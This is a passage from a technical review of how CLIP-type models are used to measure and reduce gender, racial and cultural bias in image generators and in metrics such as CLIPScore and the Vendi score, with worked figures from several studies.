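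Their method rewards a set of pictures for containing at least one clear example of each group. For each group, it takes the highest score in the set, then adds up the five results. With *r<sub>d</sub>*(*x*) for CLIP's probability that picture *x* shows group *d*, the score of a set *S* is:

$$G(S)=\sum_{d=1}^{5}\max_{x\in S} r_d(x)$$

In the simplest version, a picture's credit for a group is the amount by which the set's highest score for that group would fall if the picture were removed. If the best picture scores 0.8 for "Indian" and the next best scores 0.3, the best one gets 0.5 and the others get nothing. Another picture of a group that the set already covers well adds little.

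Onoda and colleagues tested the trained generator on occupation prompts they hadn't used in training, and labelled the pictures with CLIP and with two classifiers that played no part in training. The gaps in the table are again converted from the study's own score, and the post-training gaps are averages over three runs.

| Labels from | Gap before training | Gap after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
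| CLIP | 0.185 | 0.109 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | 0.228 | 0.114 | 50% |
| FairFace | 0.162 | 0.073 | 55% |

CLIP measured the smallest improvement, but it should have measured the largest if the generator had mainly learned to exploit CLIP's mistakes. According to FairFace, the White share fell from 57% to 27% in one run, while the Black share rose from 3% to 8% and the Indian share from 6% to 14%. The Latino share also rose, from 24% to 31%, although it was already above the 20% target.

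CLIP may work better as a reward than for counting groups because training uses its scores differently. Counting requires deciding whether "White" or "Latino" fits a picture better, while this reward compares pictures with one another on each label separately and rescales each label's scores before adding them. If CLIP gives every White face a low score for "White", the reward can still identify the picture that fits the label best. Onoda and colleagues also tested a method that assigns each picture to one group and gives less reward for common groups. It improved balance much less, reducing imbalance by 13% according to FairFace.

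The choice of classifier can also change which method looks better. With the prompt "a candid photo of a [occupation] at work", the gap measured with CLIP was 0.140 for the counting method and 0.142 for the new one. Measured with FairFace, the gaps were 0.133 and 0.107, and the new method also did better when measured with Qwen2.5-VL. These figures come from single training runs, and the difference with CLIP is tiny, but a researcher using only CLIP's labels would have seen no benefit over counting.

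Weak evidence suggests that training can overfit to CLIP. When Onoda and colleagues increased the number of pictures in each set from 5 to 13, the gap measured with CLIP fell from 0.108 to 0.095, but the gap measured with the other two classifiers rose slightly. These increases were small enough to be chance variation between runs.

The improvement was smaller on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, where the gap fell by 21% according to CLIP and 32% according to FairFace.

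The study did not include human labels. On the first generator, the gap fell by 57% when Onoda and colleagues counted only pictures on which all three classifiers agreed. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from disputed pictures, but this count leaves out most of the difficult cases. All three classifiers agreed on 14% to 26% of the pictures that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, so the shares of those two groups are the least certain.

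## Scoring generated images against a text: gender and culture

Developers also use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its prompt, so CLIP's associations can distort a comparison of image generators even when nobody labels the people in the pictures. For prompts about a country's food or festivals, CLIP can give a high score to a picture that people from that country would reject.

### How CLIPScore works

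CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between a picture and a text, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max\big(\cos(\text{image},\text{text}),\,0\big)$$

Hessel and colleagues multiply CLIP's small similarities by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. A generator's score is the average over its pictures. Some studies use another factor or none, so readers often can't compare scores from different papers.

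In one of the original tests on captions, CLIPScore's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with about 17,000 expert ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, a standard measure that needs human-written captions. CLIPScore did less well on news captions, which often depend on knowledge that isn't visible in the picture.

Developers use CLIPScore to evaluate image generators mainly because it needs no reference images and little compute. A single consumer graphics card can score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute. *EMoE* (2025), which presents a method for estimating a generator's uncertainty, notes CLIPScore's known biases but uses it because it directly measures how well images match the prompt and needs few images. FID, another common measure, needs many images and does not take the prompt into account.

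Researchers who try to make generators more balanced also use CLIP scores to check that their method hasn't made the pictures worse. *LightFair* and *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) both list similarity between picture and prompt as a measure of quality. This check is sound only if CLIP gives equally good pictures of men and women the same score.

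### Photographs of doctors and nurses

In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) scored photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images against both "doctor" and "nurse", then averaged the scores for each gender.

| Text | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Clearer photographs of the men can't explain these results, because the same photographs were used for both texts and men would have scored higher on both. But if more of the men wore white coats and more of the women wore scrubs, CLIP might have responded to clothing instead of gender. Kuchlous and colleagues also don't report the number of photographs or a margin of error, so the small difference for "doctor" is less certain than the one for "nurse".

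The scores are too high to be CLIP's raw similarities. If they include the usual factor of 2.5, the differences in cosine similarity are 0.008 and 0.024. In zero-shot classification, a shift of 0.024 would turn an even split between two labels into a split of 92% to 8%.

Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that a generator of only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. Their own averages give a smaller figure:

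| What the generator draws | "doctor" | "nurse" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only male doctors, only female nurses | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Equal numbers of men and women for both | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Only female doctors, only male nurses | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

The stereotyped generator scores 2.5% higher than the balanced one and 5.2% higher than the one that reverses the stereotype, so the "over 5%" figure matches only the second comparison.

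Percentages like these also depend on the score's scale. With cosine similarities of 0.320 and 0.312, CLIPScore would be 0.80 and 0.78, a difference of 2.6%. Some scores instead add 1 to the similarity and halve the result, which would give 0.660 and 0.656, a difference of 0.6%.

### How the mix of people changes an average

In an invented example, generator A draws 90 men and 10 women for the prompt "a photo of an engineer", and generator B draws 50 of each. CLIP gives A's pictures an average score of 0.80 for men and 0.76 for women. B's pictures are slightly better, and the average for each gender is 0.01 higher.

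| Generator | Men | Women | Average over all pictures | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% men) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.796 | 0.780 |
| B (50% men) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.790 | 0.790 |

A has the higher overall average even though B is better at drawing both men and women. The last column corrects this by averaging the scores for men and women separately, then weighting the two averages equally. This requires reliable gender labels and enough pictures of each group. With only 10 pictures of women, A's average for women would be a rough estimate.

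The same arithmetic applies when a method balances one generator's output. If the pictures stay equally good but the share of women rises from 10% to 50%, the average score falls by 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016. A small drop in the text score after debiasing is therefore weak evidence of worse pictures. For occupations that CLIP links with women, adding men would also lower the score.

Both debiasing studies also report how similar each new picture is to the one the original generator produced from the same starting noise, and they treat higher similarity as better. Changing a man into a woman will usually lower this similarity, even if the picture is no worse.

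A difference in scores between groups is also a doubtful measure of fairness. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), a study of generated scenes with people from several cultures, measures fairness as the absolute difference in alignment scores and counts lower values as fairer. Even the real photographs of doctors and nurses would look unfair by this kind of measure.

### A condition for a fair score

Kuchlous and colleagues define a condition, called multiaccuracy, that would prevent the mix of people from distorting the average. For each group of pictures, the average automatic score must lie within a margin α of the average true match with the prompt. In practice the true match would have to come from human ratings of a fixed set of pictures, which researchers could then use to check any automatic score.

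Suppose pictures of men and women truly match a prompt equally well on average, and the score meets this condition for both. Then, by their theorem, a generator's average score lies within α of the true value, whatever share of men and women it draws. This is because the overall average is a weighted mean of the two group averages, which are both within α of the true value. The average scores of two such generators can therefore differ by at most 2α, no matter how different their gender ratios are.

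In the test with photographs, if men and women match each text equally well, α must be at least half the difference between their scores. That makes α at least 0.010 for "doctor" and 0.031 for "nurse".

The condition only concerns averages, so an unfair score can still meet it. Suppose the true matches are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both genders, and a score is perfect for pictures of men but gives every picture of a woman 0.5. Both averages are correct, but if a good generator's pictures all have a true match of 0.9, its pictures of men would score 0.9 and its pictures of women 0.5. A stricter version, multicalibration, prevents this by requiring accurate averages at every level of true match.

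CLIP's text embeddings alone show a similar skew. "Doctor" was closer to "male doctor" (0.962) than to "female doctor" (0.947). Of 12 occupations, nine were closer to the male version, with the largest difference for "firefighter". The other three, "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser", were closer to the female version.

Kuchlous and colleagues prove that such a skew makes the score unfair if pictures of male doctors have nearly the same embedding as the text "male doctor", and likewise for women. The proof doesn't apply to CLIP, because the modality gap keeps image embeddings far from all text embeddings. Comparing texts still gives a useful warning of possible unfairness in CLIP.

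### Keeping the higher of two scores

The remedy they propose scores each picture of a doctor against "male doctor" and "female doctor" instead of "doctor", and keeps the higher score. An invented example shows why this can help:

| Picture | "doctor" | "male doctor" | "female doctor" | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Woman | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Each picture is compared with a text that names the gender of the person shown, so the man's advantage on the plain word "doctor" no longer affects the score. In tests on the doctor and nurse photographs, the score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. Kuchlous and colleagues also tried averaging the picture embeddings before scoring them, but that was about as biased as the ordinary method.

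The remedy has several limits:

- It doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Men's pictures may still be closer to "male doctor" than women's pictures are to "female doctor".
- Someone has to decide which groups to list for each prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues mention Google's Gemini, which added diversity to historical scenes where it was inaccurate.
- With only two texts, a doctor who looks neither clearly male nor clearly female may match both poorly and get a lower score.
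- They tested it on only two occupations and only for gender.

Unlike methods that debias CLIP itself, this remedy leaves the embeddings unchanged, so researchers can apply it to any CLIP model and compare the result with the ordinary score.

### Biased prompts with balanced training pictures

In a separate experiment, Kuchlous and colleagues tested whether a skew in text embeddings can also affect the images a generator produces. They trained a small generator from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated job, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. All the people were White and had black hair.

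The prompts used embeddings from an older word model, not CLIP. In that model, "nurse" is closer to "woman" (0.441) than to "man" (0.255), "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" is about equally close to both. The researchers removed unclear pictures from the generated set, and two reviewers labelled the rest.

| Prompt | Pictures labelled | Women |
|---|---|---|
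| "nurse" | 109 | 59.6% |
| "person" | 139 | 50.4% |
| "philosopher" | 130 | 44.6% |

The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the figure for philosophers alone is within sampling error of 50%. Because the training pictures were balanced, the result supports the claim that biased prompt embeddings can cause biased pictures. The effect was modest, and the pictures were only 64 pixels wide and often of poor quality.

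This suggests that bias in the generator and bias in CLIPScore could reinforce each other. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, receives its prompts as CLIP embeddings. If its text encoder and the CLIP model used for scoring both link nurses with women, the generator will tend to draw nurses as women, and its pictures will score higher as a result. Across 146 professions, Kuchlous and colleagues found a mild correlation between the gender skew in CLIP's text embeddings and the gender ratio in Stable Diffusion's pictures, but the generator's unbalanced training data could also explain this.

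### CuRe: 300 cultural items from 64 countries

With culture, the more basic problem is that CLIP-type scores often don't reflect whether a picture is right. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, collected 300 items such as foods, clothes, buildings and festivals, and had three generators draw them from their names. Three people from each item's country rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on three questions:

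- How likely is it that this image can be found in your country?
- How likely is it that this is an image of the named item?
- How similar is it to four real photographs of the item?

The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and several automatic scores for images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The first three rows use SigLIP 2, Google's CLIP-type model, with different texts.

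| Score | Found in country | Shows the item | Like real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the country only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Text with the item's name | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| CuRe's combined score | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| HPS v2 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| PickScore | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

CuRe's combined score averages an image's similarity to the item's name and its similarity to the item's category and country, such as "dumpling" and "Ghana". HPS v2 and PickScore were trained on people's choices between generated images. Gemini is a Google model that can answer questions about images.

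How well the scores predicted the ratings depended heavily on the wording of the text. Comparing a picture with the country alone barely predicted the ratings, while comparing it with the name of the item predicted them moderately well. The differences among the better scores are small, and none is a good substitute for asking people. Noise in the ratings may explain part of the weakness, since each average comes from three people per country.

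CLIP-type scores can be nearly equal for images that people rate very differently. In a comparison of two hats generated by FLUX.1 [dev], people gave the Mexican sombrero the highest possible rating for cultural fit, 1.00 after rescaling, and gave the toquilla, a hat from Ecuador, only 0.17. An earlier score based on similarity with the country was almost the same for both, at 0.13 and 0.11.

Average scores can also put generators in the wrong order. The next table compares the average rating on the first question with CuRe's combined score, calculated with three CLIP-type models.

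| Generator | People's rating | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 0.225 | 0.251 | 0.115 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2.81 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.094 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.107 |

People rated Stable Diffusion 3.5 about a quarter of a point higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but OpenAI's CLIP scored the two almost equally. All three scoring models also rated version 1.5 clearly higher than FLUX, while people rated it about the same as FLUX or slightly lower.

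Rege and colleagues suspect that shared training data inflates some scores, because the Stable Diffusion generators and one of the CLIP models were both trained on LAION-2B. That can't be the whole explanation, since Stable Diffusion also scored higher than FLUX with the other two CLIP models.

### CulturalFrames: greetings, festivals and family life

In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 983 prompts about customs in ten countries, such as "Families sharing dumplings during Chinese New Year celebration". People from each country checked the prompts, and four generators then produced 3,637 pictures.

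Three people from the relevant country rated each picture. They judged its quality, its overall merit, how well it matched the prompt and whether it contained stereotypes. For the match, they considered both what the prompt stated and what people would expect to see. For example, raters might expect a picture of a Hindu wedding to include a priest and a sacred fire, even if the prompt mentions neither. They found that the picture did not fully match in 44% of cases.

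CLIPScore consistently matched these ratings poorly. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on human judgments of images, was the best automatic scorer of how well images matched the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.31. VIEScore, which asks GPT-4o for a score and an explanation, reached 0.30. Individual raters had a correlation of only 0.38 with one another, so the best scores were not far below human agreement.

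Raters sometimes disagreed about how serious an error was. Two raters noticed that a picture of China's Laba Festival showed the wrong porridge, but one scored the match 0 and the other 0.5. This disagreement lowers every automatic score's correlation with the ratings, but it doesn't explain why CLIPScore did worse than other scores on the same ratings.

Training on human judgments seems to be one reason for the difference. The model on which UnifiedReward is based reached a correlation of only 0.17 without this training, which didn't focus on culture. But such training doesn't always help, since HPS v2, a CLIP model further trained on people's preferences, also had fairly low correlations.

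The better scores still miss cultural details. One rater objected that the food in a picture of a Japanese family at New Year looked like sushi instead of *osechi-ryori*, the traditional New Year dishes. VIEScore's explanation described the dishes as accurate. VIEScore's explanations averaged 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they covered the raters' complaints.

### Other tests of agreement

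Results from other studies depend on the question studied. *CultureScore* (2026) compared scores for single video frames with the judgments of 45 people from nine countries. CLIPScore's rank correlation with their judgments was −0.22, which was not statistically significant.

*When Cultures Move* (2026), another study of generated video, reports better results for CLIP-based scores. Their correlations with a vision-language model's judgments were 0.61 to 0.66 for the people shown, 0.40 to 0.53 for actions and 0.40 to 0.71 for locations. The correlation was near zero for overall relevance to a country. This fits CuRe's finding that CLIP-type scores work better with a concrete text than with the name of a country. However, the judgments came from another model, which may share some of CLIP's mistakes.

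### Errors that differ by country

Poor agreement with people's ratings doesn't by itself make CLIPScore biased against a country, and CLIPScore can be biased even when agreement is fairly high. Suppose people rate three pictures from each of two countries 2, 3 and 4. CLIPScore gives the first country's pictures 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78, and the second country's 0.67, 0.70 and 0.73. It ranks the pictures within each country in the same order as people do, and the rank correlation over all six is 0.72, far higher than in CuRe or CulturalFrames. But it scores the second country's pictures 0.05 lower than the first country's pictures that people rated the same.

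A score can also be uninformative without favouring any country, if its average is the same everywhere but it is unrelated to people's ratings in every country.

CuRe and CulturalFrames calculated their correlations with the countries combined, so those figures can't show whether CLIP's error differs between countries. Average human ratings alone can't show this either. In CulturalFrames, raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores, but each country's raters saw only pictures for their own country, so they may have seen worse pictures or judged more strictly. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia judged pictures differently and that common automatic scores didn't fully reflect these differences. It recommends asking people both inside and outside the region shown to judge the pictures.

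The clearest evidence of a cultural skew comes from changing the caption while keeping the picture. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) added adjectives to simple captions of photographs, such as "African bed" or "American bed". CLIPScore fell by about 7% with "African" and rose by about 1% with "American" or "European". In a sample of 480 pairs covering all their changes to pictures and captions, a majority of raters accepted both versions for 97% of the pairs.

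Some of this drop could reflect correct recognition, because the photographs came from COCO, which shows mostly Western scenes, and the bed may have looked American. However, a drop of about 5% also appeared with captions that people had written themselves. Words that CLIP's text encoder places closer to negative adjectives also tended to lower the score more, with a correlation of about 0.7. That suggests the skew comes partly from the text encoder.

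A 7% drop would be larger than many differences between systems. The study estimated a 16% risk that a change in cultural wording would reverse the CLIPScore ranking of two captioning systems only 0.7% apart.

CLIPScore's accuracy also seems to depend on language. *SoS* (2026) tested whether generated images reflect the culture named in a prompt or the language the prompt is written in. Labels based on CLIPScore agreed with human labels 78.2% of the time overall, but CLIPScore underperformed on all non-European languages. CLIP also gives lower similarity scores to objects from poor homes, which could add to the error for some countries.

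One study found almost equal scores across countries, but that isn't good evidence of fairness. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had generators edit pictures repeatedly, and human ratings of quality fell by an average of 44.2% over the edits while CLIPScore rose slightly. Since CLIPScore didn't reflect such a large decline, it could easily fail to reflect differences between countries too.

If CLIPScore is too low by the same amount for every picture from one country, the error cancels when a researcher compares two generators on the same prompts, but not when the researcher compares one generator's scores for Ghana and Germany. The country comparison needs human ratings of pictures for both countries, with at least some people rating both sets.

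## Measuring variety by distances between CLIP embeddings

Researchers can measure variety by the distances between CLIP image embeddings without using CLIP to label images as "White" or "Latino". But the result still depends on which differences between images CLIP's image encoder represents as distance.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in 2022, and many studies of image generators now use it. For a set of *n* pictures, a program calculates the score in four steps:

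1. It takes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings and arranges the results in an *n* × *n* matrix. The diagonal contains only ones, because each picture is identical to itself.
2. It divides the matrix by *n* and finds its eigenvalues, written λ. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like shares. They show how the set divides among independent directions in the embedding space.
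3. It calculates the entropy of these shares, which is zero if one share is 1 and highest if all the shares are equal.
4. It raises *e* to the entropy, which turns it into an effective number of distinct pictures.

$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

With two pictures of similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi score |
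|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |

Two identical pictures therefore count as one and two unrelated pictures count as two.

The effective number given by the Vendi score can be much lower than the number of people shown. If every pair of photographs in a set had exactly the average similarity from Wolfe and Caliskan's FairFace test (0.573 for White people and 0.626 for Indian people), sets of 100 photographs, each of a different person, would have Vendi scores of 13.8 and 10.6. The score for White people would be 30% higher than the score for Indian people, while the mean cosine distance would be 14% higher.

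### What counts as a difference

Clothes, background and style can affect the score more than the people shown do. Suppose one set shows the same man in four different places, and each pair of pictures has a CLIP similarity of 0.70. Another set shows four people of different genders and ethnicities in the same office, and each pair has a similarity of 0.85. The Vendi score is 2.18 for the one man and 1.61 for the four people. These similarities are invented, but the formula allows this result.

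Printed text is an extreme case of bias in CLIP embeddings. In one experiment, researchers printed the words "cassette player" over photographs divided equally among ten kinds of things, including dogs, churches and golf balls. CLIP classified 78.7% of the photographs as cassette players. When the researchers added more kinds to a set, the Vendi score only weakly reflected the growing variety.

They corrected most of the problem by estimating the part of an image embedding that can be predicted from the text's embedding, then removing it. CLIP then classified 12.0% of the photographs as cassette players. Simply subtracting the text's embedding didn't work, because CLIP then classified 49.7% as French horns. Generated pictures of people at work can contain name badges, shop signs and lettering on uniforms, and a researcher would have to know the wording to apply the correction.

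### A test against human judgements

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested the Vendi score against people's judgements in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. They first showed that "Which set is more diverse?" is a poor question unless you specify what should vary. In a pilot, for example, they compared roses in eight colours, which are more diverse in colour, with eight kinds of red flower, which are more diverse in species.

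Human experts gave the intended answer for 26.7% of comparisons between sets of eight pictures when the question didn't name the attribute. Naming the attribute raised this to 53.3%, and asking people to count the different colours, materials or styles in each set before answering raised it to 77.9%.

The main test used the counting task with 86 pairs of a thing and an attribute, such as apples and colour. Five generators made 20 pictures for each prompt, and the researchers randomly combined them into sets of eight. Five people judged each comparison, and they largely agreed.

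The researchers then calculated Vendi scores with several embeddings. Three came from models that use only the image. Two of these models were trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and the third, DINOv2, was trained on unlabeled images. The other embeddings, from CLIP and Google's PaLI, combined the image with text about the object or attribute.

With ties excluded, the Vendi score picked the same set as people about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The embeddings did about equally well. Accuracy rose to about 80% in the quarter of comparisons where people's counts differed by more than four, and the image-only models did best there. The paper's closing discussion gives the 80% figure without repeating that it applies only to these easier cases.

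No embedding was good at recognising sets that people found equally diverse. Adding a relevant text didn't consistently help. An unrelated question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", worked about as well as a question about the attribute.

Some of these errors average out when a study uses many prompts. Albuquerque and colleagues report that none of the embeddings reversed the conclusions people reached when comparing the generators. But averaging wouldn't help if one generator consistently produced more varied backgrounds and those backgrounds increased the distances between embeddings.

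The results provide little evidence about people in generated images, because the researchers excluded prompts about people. They also tested CLIP only with a combined image and text embedding, whereas most diversity studies use the image embedding alone. The 65% figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about measuring demographic diversity with CLIP, but it is not an error rate for that use.

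Counting may work better for models too. On the pilot pictures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the variants in each set and was more accurate than the human raters.

### CLIP compared with questions about the pictures

Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, compared CLIP distances with a question-answering model for detecting social biases. For a prompt such as "a philosopher", a language model suggested biases to check and wrote alternative prompts that each changed one attribute, such as gender or culture. Stable Diffusion generated 48 images for each prompt. The method treats it as a bias if the original prompt's images are much closer to those from one alternative than to those from the others.

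One version of the method measures closeness by the average cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The other uses MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, to answer questions such as "What is the ethnicity of the person in the image?" It then compares how often each answer occurs in the two sets of images by dividing the overlap by the combined total.

Suppose the model labels 40 of the original 48 people male and 8 female, and labels everyone in one alternative set male and everyone in the other female. Using only these labels, the original set's overlap is 40/56 (0.71) with the male set and 8/88 (0.09) with the female set. With two alternatives, the bias score is the difference between the two overlaps, 0.62. If the score instead used average CLIP similarities with the same two sets, and these were 0.80 and 0.74, it would be only 0.06.

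A low score is harmless if a researcher is comparing gender bias between generators, but it matters if they are ranking different biases, because CLIP may separate some groups more than others. If CLIP places images of men and women further apart than images of Black and White people, gender will look like the larger bias even when race is just as unbalanced.

People rated how strongly they saw several biases in samples of ten pictures. The table shows how well each method matched their ratings.

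| Measure of agreement | CLIP | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest bias | 50% | 75% |
| Rank correlation over all biases | 0.07 | 0.51 |

In Shukla's example, people saw more racial bias than gender bias in the pictures, and the question-answering method matched their order better than CLIP did. The near-zero rank correlation suggests that CLIP is a poor way to decide which bias is largest, though a single example can't show how often it confuses race with gender.

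The comparison favours question answering in one respect, because the questions specified what MiniGPT-v2 should look for. In a separate check, MiniGPT-v2 missed about 17% of the features that people recognised. Shukla used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, so newer generators and question-answering models could give different results.

### A space for differences between people

Another solution is to keep the distances but remove what has nothing to do with the people. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, did this with CoCa, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They call the result PATHS (Perception-Aligned Text-derived Human representation Space) and built it in three steps:

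1. They embedded phrases that combined 100 nouns for people, such as "bride", with adjectives about religion, age, disability, gender and other attributes. They found the directions in which the embeddings varied most as the adjective changed and averaged these over the nouns. Projecting an image onto the resulting directions reduced its embedding from 1,408 numbers to 12.
2. They added places to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", to find directions linked to the background, and removed those.
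3. They showed people 30,000 groups of three photographs and asked which person was most different. They used the answers to adjust the distances.

The first two steps removed only part of the unwanted information. A simple classifier could still tell pictures apart by features such as indoors or outdoors, although its score fell from 96% to 80% (50% is chance). For differences between people, the score fell from 97% to 91%.

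In a test of PATHS, a program chose, from 100 pictures, nine that were relevant to a search and far apart in the space. Raters in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines judged whether these nine showed a more diverse group of people than the nine most relevant pictures. The table gives the percentage of searches where diversity rose minus the percentage where it fell.

| Distances based on | Occupation pictures | Close-ups of varied people |
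|---|---|---|
| Original CoCa embeddings | −30.6 | +55.6 |
| Skin tone and gender classifiers | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

The occupation pictures came from an image search and included drawings and scenes where people were small. Choosing pictures that were far apart in the original embeddings made the people less diverse, because the program tended to pick pictures with unusual styles and settings. With close-ups, the same embeddings worked as well as PATHS. CLIP distances are probably more reliable for generated portraits than for scenes of people at work, though this experiment didn't test CLIP.

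PATHS also reflects its raters' priorities. In 100 groups of three photographs, one person differed from the other two in gender expression and another differed in skin tone. The raters chose the person with the different gender expression 81 times and the one with the different skin tone 11 times. They also considered a hijab a bigger difference than skin tone. A measure that follows these judgements may score a group of men and women with similar skin tones above a group of women with different skin tones. That score could hide a lack of racial diversity, even if viewers agree with it.

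Only eight people rated the final selections, and Srinivasan and colleagues say they did not fully match the human judgements in the third step. They tested photographs from searches and suggest studying generated images in future work.

### Clusters instead of labels

*Stable Bias* uses clusters of portraits, generated from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, instead of distances between individual images. Luccioni and colleagues used these clusters to compare pictures of 146 professions generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2.

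Entropy summarises how evenly the profession pictures are spread over the clusters. As with the Vendi score, it can be converted into an effective number, in this case of clusters. An even split between two clusters gives an effective number of 2, and a 90/10 split gives 1.38.

The researchers used BLIP embeddings and repeated the calculation with CLIP for comparison. The table shows their results with 12 clusters, converted into effective numbers.

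| Generator | With BLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

CLIP and BLIP ranked the generators in the same order, but the differences were smaller with CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 92% more diverse than DALL·E 2 with BLIP and 40% more diverse with CLIP. This is probably because CLIP responded more to parts of the picture other than the person. It spread portraits from the same prompt over more clusters than BLIP did, which makes a generator that repeats one type of person look more varied. The difference was again smaller with CLIP when 48 clusters were used.

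A separate test supports this ordering of the models. Among the gendered captions written by an image-captioning model, 38% mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. The captioning model has its own biases, but it doesn't use the clusters.

Entropy doesn't show which people are missing. For DALL·E 2, 74% of the profession pictures fell into a single cluster, made up mainly of portraits from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender or ethnicity. The entropy would be the same if that cluster contained portraits of Black women instead. Entropy over all professions can also hide stereotypes, since a generator that draws only male engineers and only female nurses still uses several clusters. Researchers therefore need to look at the contents of the clusters and at each profession separately.

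The clusters also reflect how the three generators draw people. One of the 12 BLIP clusters consisted almost entirely of portraits from prompts for Native American and other Indigenous people, but none came from DALL·E 2, whose portraits for the same prompts fell in other clusters. A difference in drawing style can therefore look like a difference in the people shown.

### Pictures of "a person"

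Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used CLIP distances to study the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates by default. They generated 50 pictures of "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 prompts that added a gender, a continent or a country. To compare two sets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs of pictures, one from each set. The table shows the average similarity between the "person" pictures and some of the other sets.

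| Compared with pictures of | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from the USA | 0.77 |
| A person from Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| A person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

The researchers recognise that CLIP's biases could affect these figures, but reply that the results correctly show the generator's biases because Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP embeddings. This doesn't solve the problem, because Stable Diffusion uses only a text encoder while the comparison uses an image encoder, and a measuring error is still an error even if the generator shares it. The generator and the comparison may also have used different CLIP models. According to *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP text encoder, while version 1.4 uses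 OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

CLIP's link between the word "American" and White faces can't directly explain the result, because the comparison uses no text. But differences in how tightly CLIP clusters each group's pictures could affect it. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between pictures of men, 0.74 between pictures of women, and 0.60 between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. A balanced set of "person" pictures would have an average similarity of 0.65 to the pictures of men and 0.67 to the pictures of women, so it would look slightly more female than male.

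In Wolfe and Caliskan's photographs, the embeddings of women were closer together than those of men. If that also holds for these generated pictures, CLIP's error made the generator's bias toward men look smaller than it was. In the example, the set would have to contain 79% men to be 0.05 closer to the men than to the women.

The difference between countries is too large to be a small measurement error, but skin colour may not be its only cause. If the generator gave people from Papua New Guinea traditional dress and a village background, those features would also lower the similarity. That would still be a stereotype in the generator, but a different one from treating light skin as the default.

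Ghosh and Caliskan also inspected the pictures and found that the people shown by default were light-skinned, which supports the finding about skin colour without relying on CLIP. They chose not to classify anyone's gender, so the finding about men has less independent support.

They did rate pairs of pictures on a five-step scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and these ratings agreed strongly with CLIP's similarities once they divided those into five ranges. But the border between the top two ranges was 0.63, just below the figure for men (0.64) and above the figure for women (0.59). Ratings of overall similarity also don't show whether gender, clothing or something else made two pictures alike.

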